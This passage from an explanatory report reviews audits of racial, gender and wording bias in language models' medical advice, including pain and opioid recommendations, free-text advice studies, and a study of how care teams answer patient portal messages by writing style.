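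The evidence that differences are small is stronger for pain ratings than for opioids. All but one of the 238 differences in pain ratings on the Q-Pain cases were reliably smaller than a quarter of a point. For opioids, the researchers could not rule out a 10-point difference in 9 of the 238 comparisons. Nine of the 17 configurations that answered these cases offered the White man an opioid at least 95 percent of the time, so they could hardly have offered one more often to anyone else.

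### How often an answer changes by itself

Some audits count how often a model changes its decision when the patient's race changes. But a model may also change its decision when the prompt stays the same. The pain researchers call the rate of these changes the noise floor, and they measured it by giving a model the same prompt with different random seeds.

Google's Gemma 3 12B changed its decision about a strong opioid in 17.9 percent of pairs of identical prompts run with different seeds. The prompts stated the patient's race and sex, and when these were changed too, the figure rose to 19.3 percent. An audit that reported only the second figure could make the model look very sensitive to race and sex, although changing them added only 1.4 percentage points. Across the Q-Pain results, the median increase was half a point and the largest was 4.2 points.

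The choice of names can also create a false result. In the first experiment, Gemma 3 seemed to rate pain slightly higher for every group than for White men. The researchers used two names for each group, and nearly all of the difference came from one of the White men's names, Greg Baker. The other groups' ratings were on average 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker's, but only 0.01 points higher than those of Todd Walsh, the other White man. If Greg Baker had been the only White man, the audit might have reported a bias against White men. Tonneau and colleagues guard against this by using 50 names per group, but they use only one AAVE version of each question.

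A poorly chosen task can hide a bias. In a pilot, the cases included the patient's own pain rating. Two models repeated that number in every answer, and the other two did so in 61 and 83 percent of answers. A model that copies the rating has little chance to show bias, so the researchers removed the rating from the main experiments.

Answers differed far more between models than between patients. With race stated, Gemma 3 12B recommended the high opioid dose for the White man in 6 percent of answers, while Llama 3.2 3B did so in 93 percent. A more precise copy of Gemma 3 from an online provider recommended the high dose about 25 percentage points more often than the compressed copy on the researchers' own computer. The two copies also ran on different software, so precision may not be the cause. In these cases, a hospital's choice of model could affect the advice much more than the patient's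 race.

Other medical audits have found mixed results on whether models treat patients differently by race. According to the pain audit's review of earlier work, GPT-2 and GPT-3 treated pain differently across race and gender groups, while GPT-4 and Gemini showed no effect of race in 40 real cases. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 predicted higher costs and longer hospital stays for White patients. In one audit of emergency triage, a history of psychiatric illness or homelessness led to harmful changes in priority, but race did not. Newer models may be less biased about pain, but these audits used different cases and prompts, so they can't show that the models improved.

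### Free-text advice

Kondrup and Imouza (2025), in *Dr. Bias*, studied the written explanations that a yes-or-no format leaves out. They had Llama-3-8B write medical questions without telling it who was asking. They then put a short description of the patient before each question and asked the model for advice. The descriptions combined four age groups, three sexes (male, female and intersex) and seven ethnic groups. Asking 500 questions for each of the 84 combinations produced 42,000 answers.

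Black patients and two Indigenous groups (American Indians or Alaska Natives, and Native Hawaiians or Pacific Islanders) got the longest advice in all five medical areas. Their advice also tended to be harder to read, especially for the Indigenous groups. White, Asian and Hispanic patients got the shortest advice, with the lowest reading grade levels. The differences in length and readability were about twice as large when the researchers compared combinations of sex and ethnicity instead of ethnicity alone.

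The study finds a racial difference, but it is not clear that the difference is harmful, because Kondrup and Imouza did not assess whether the advice was correct, and longer advice may contain useful warnings as well as padding. They also scored how strongly each answer suggested a medical emergency, which is closer to what a yes-or-no question measures. The largest ethnic difference they report on this score is 0.0041, between White patients and Native Hawaiians or Pacific Islanders.

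The readability scores also look suspicious. Advice to women had an average Flesch–Kincaid grade of 22.7, far beyond the end of a university degree. Combined with the other reported readability score, this implies sentences averaging about 40 words. Chat models don't usually write sentences that long, but they do write lists, and a scoring program may count a list without full stops as one long sentence. So some of the difference in difficulty could come from formatting.

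### Changes in wording

Models can also give different advice because of how a message is written, even when its medical content stays the same. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) reports the MIT experiment in which typos and informal language made models recommend staying at home more often. Such changes also made the recommendations less accurate. A group whose messages contain more of these features could get worse advice even from a model that never infers who is writing.

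They report group differences by gender, not race. Treatment recommendations differed between men and women, and between patients the model inferred to be men and those it inferred to be women. The second comparison has the same weakness as a gap by inferred race, because the researchers can't assign the gender a model infers.

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MIRA*, varied wording more systematically, but did not vary race. They wrote 60 low-risk health questions in English and Chinese, in formal and colloquial language, and with signs of high or low health literacy. The high-literacy versions used correct medical terms and a clear structure, while the low-literacy versions asked for the same information in less technical, less organised language. They also varied how the question was introduced, and gave the resulting 4,320 prompts to five models.

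All five models answered the questions, but they gave less complete answers to the low-literacy versions. Another model scored how much important information each answer left out, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 5 is worst. Low-literacy wording raised the score by 0.12 points on average, whereas colloquial language had almost no effect. The low-literacy effect was consistent but small compared with the 0.79-point gap between the models with the worst and best average scores, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

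In the two studies of free text, Kondrup and Imouza treat longer and more complex advice as a disadvantage for the patients who get it, while Xu and colleagues treat missing information as the harm. By Xu and colleagues' standard, the longer advice to Black patients in *Dr. Bias* might even be better. To settle this, a study would have to measure both what an answer contains and what patients understand.

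Xu and colleagues also collected 300 real posts by people asking for medical help, half from Reddit and half from the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu. They used the posts to check whether models that left out more information on the artificial prompts also did so on real ones. The rankings agreed fairly well, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.87, though these are based on only ten points (five models in two languages). The check supports the ranking of models, but it doesn't show that real people with low health literacy get less information than others.

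They then tried instructing models to keep the medical content the same for everyone and adapt only the style. Models were also told to include explanations, warning signs and next steps, and to leave out standard disclaimers and empty reassurance. The table gives the average score for missing information, where lower is better.

| Model | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
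| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.32 | 2.14 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 2.25 | 2.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.95 | 2.88 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.30 | 2.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.16 | 2.21 |

With the instruction, four models improved on average and DeepSeek got slightly worse. But these averages combine the high-literacy and low-literacy versions, so they can't show whether the gap between the two narrowed. If the instruction improved answers to both versions equally, the gap would remain.

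### How care teams respond to patients' messages

People who read patients' messages also seem to respond to writing style. Mitchell Tang and colleagues studied this in *Care Team Response to Patient Portal Message Content and Writing Style* (JAMA Network Open, August 24, 2026). They analysed 3.6 million message threads that 511,020 adults sent to primary care clinicians at Mass General Brigham, a large Massachusetts health system, between 2021 and 2023. HealthDay (2026) reports that 3.7 percent of the threads, about 134,000, came from Black patients.

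In most of the practices, a nurse or medical assistant reads a message first and decides whether to answer it or pass it on. Medical Economics' *How patients write portal messages may decide whether their physician ever sees* (2026) reports that Black patients were 1.1 percentage points less likely than White patients to get any reply, and 3.7 points less likely to get one from the clinician they had written to. These differences are adjusted for patients' clinical characteristics, the practice, the clinician and the time of the message.

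The researchers then measured how much of the 3.7-point gap the message's topic and style accounted for. Style, which included length, reading level, sentiment, punctuation, politeness and the opening line, accounted for 48 percent of the gap, or about 1.8 points. Topic accounted for 5.7 percent, or about 0.2 points. The "about half" in summaries of the study therefore refers to the gap in replies from the intended clinician, not to the gap in whether a patient got any reply.

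A message's opening line and length were strongly associated with who replied. The intended clinician answered 38.7 percent of messages that began with the clinician's last name and 25.7 percent of those with no greeting. The intended clinician also answered 49.7 percent of messages of 200 words or more, but only 21.0 percent of those of 25 words or fewer. Patients from marginalised groups more often sent short messages without question marks or exclamation marks.

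These percentages separate style from content less cleanly than they appear to. The researchers sorted messages into 20 topics, which leaves a lot of medical detail unmeasured. A 200-word message about blood pressure probably describes more symptoms than a 20-word one, and a nurse may forward it for that reason. The analysis would then count length as style, even though it partly reflects content. The study also can't show that style caused the difference in replies, although Medical Economics notes that the pattern was consistent across topics and patient groups.

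The study supports one part of the argument about language models, namely that features of a text can be linked to both the writer's race and the response. Both studies also compare a racial gap before and after accounting for style, and their results look similar at first. Style accounts for 48 percent of the gap in replies, and controlling for readability removes 38 percent of LLaMA's gap by inferred race.

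Those percentages are similar by coincidence, because they describe different things. Real Black and White patients wrote the messages in their own style. In the other case, LLaMA guessed the user's race, and much of the difference in readability comes from chatbot replies and lines that the researchers added. The gaps also run in opposite directions, since Black patients heard from their clinician less often, while LLaMA recommended care more often when it guessed that the user was Black.

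The outcomes differ as well. A nurse's reply may be as good as a doctor's, and the data don't include the advice itself. Staff may also be able to see a patient's name and medical record, so race could influence them directly.

Medical staff and language models may also respond to style for different reasons. In Columbia Mailman School of Public Health's *Study Finds How Patients Write Their Messages May Affect Whether Their Doctor*, Tang points out that nurses and assistants have to judge messages quickly, so style may understandably influence them. A language model isn't under the same time pressure, but it may have learned from text written by people who were. Tang and colleagues warn that AI trained on the same data can reproduce the bias.

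A hospital that wanted a model to sort its messages could test for this by giving the model real messages with and without a greeting, or in full and shortened versions with the same medical facts, and checking whether it forwards different ones to the doctor. Clinicians could judge which messages needed a doctor, so the hospital would know which changes were errors. If the hospital also had the patients' self-reported race, it could check whether those errors affected Black patients more often.
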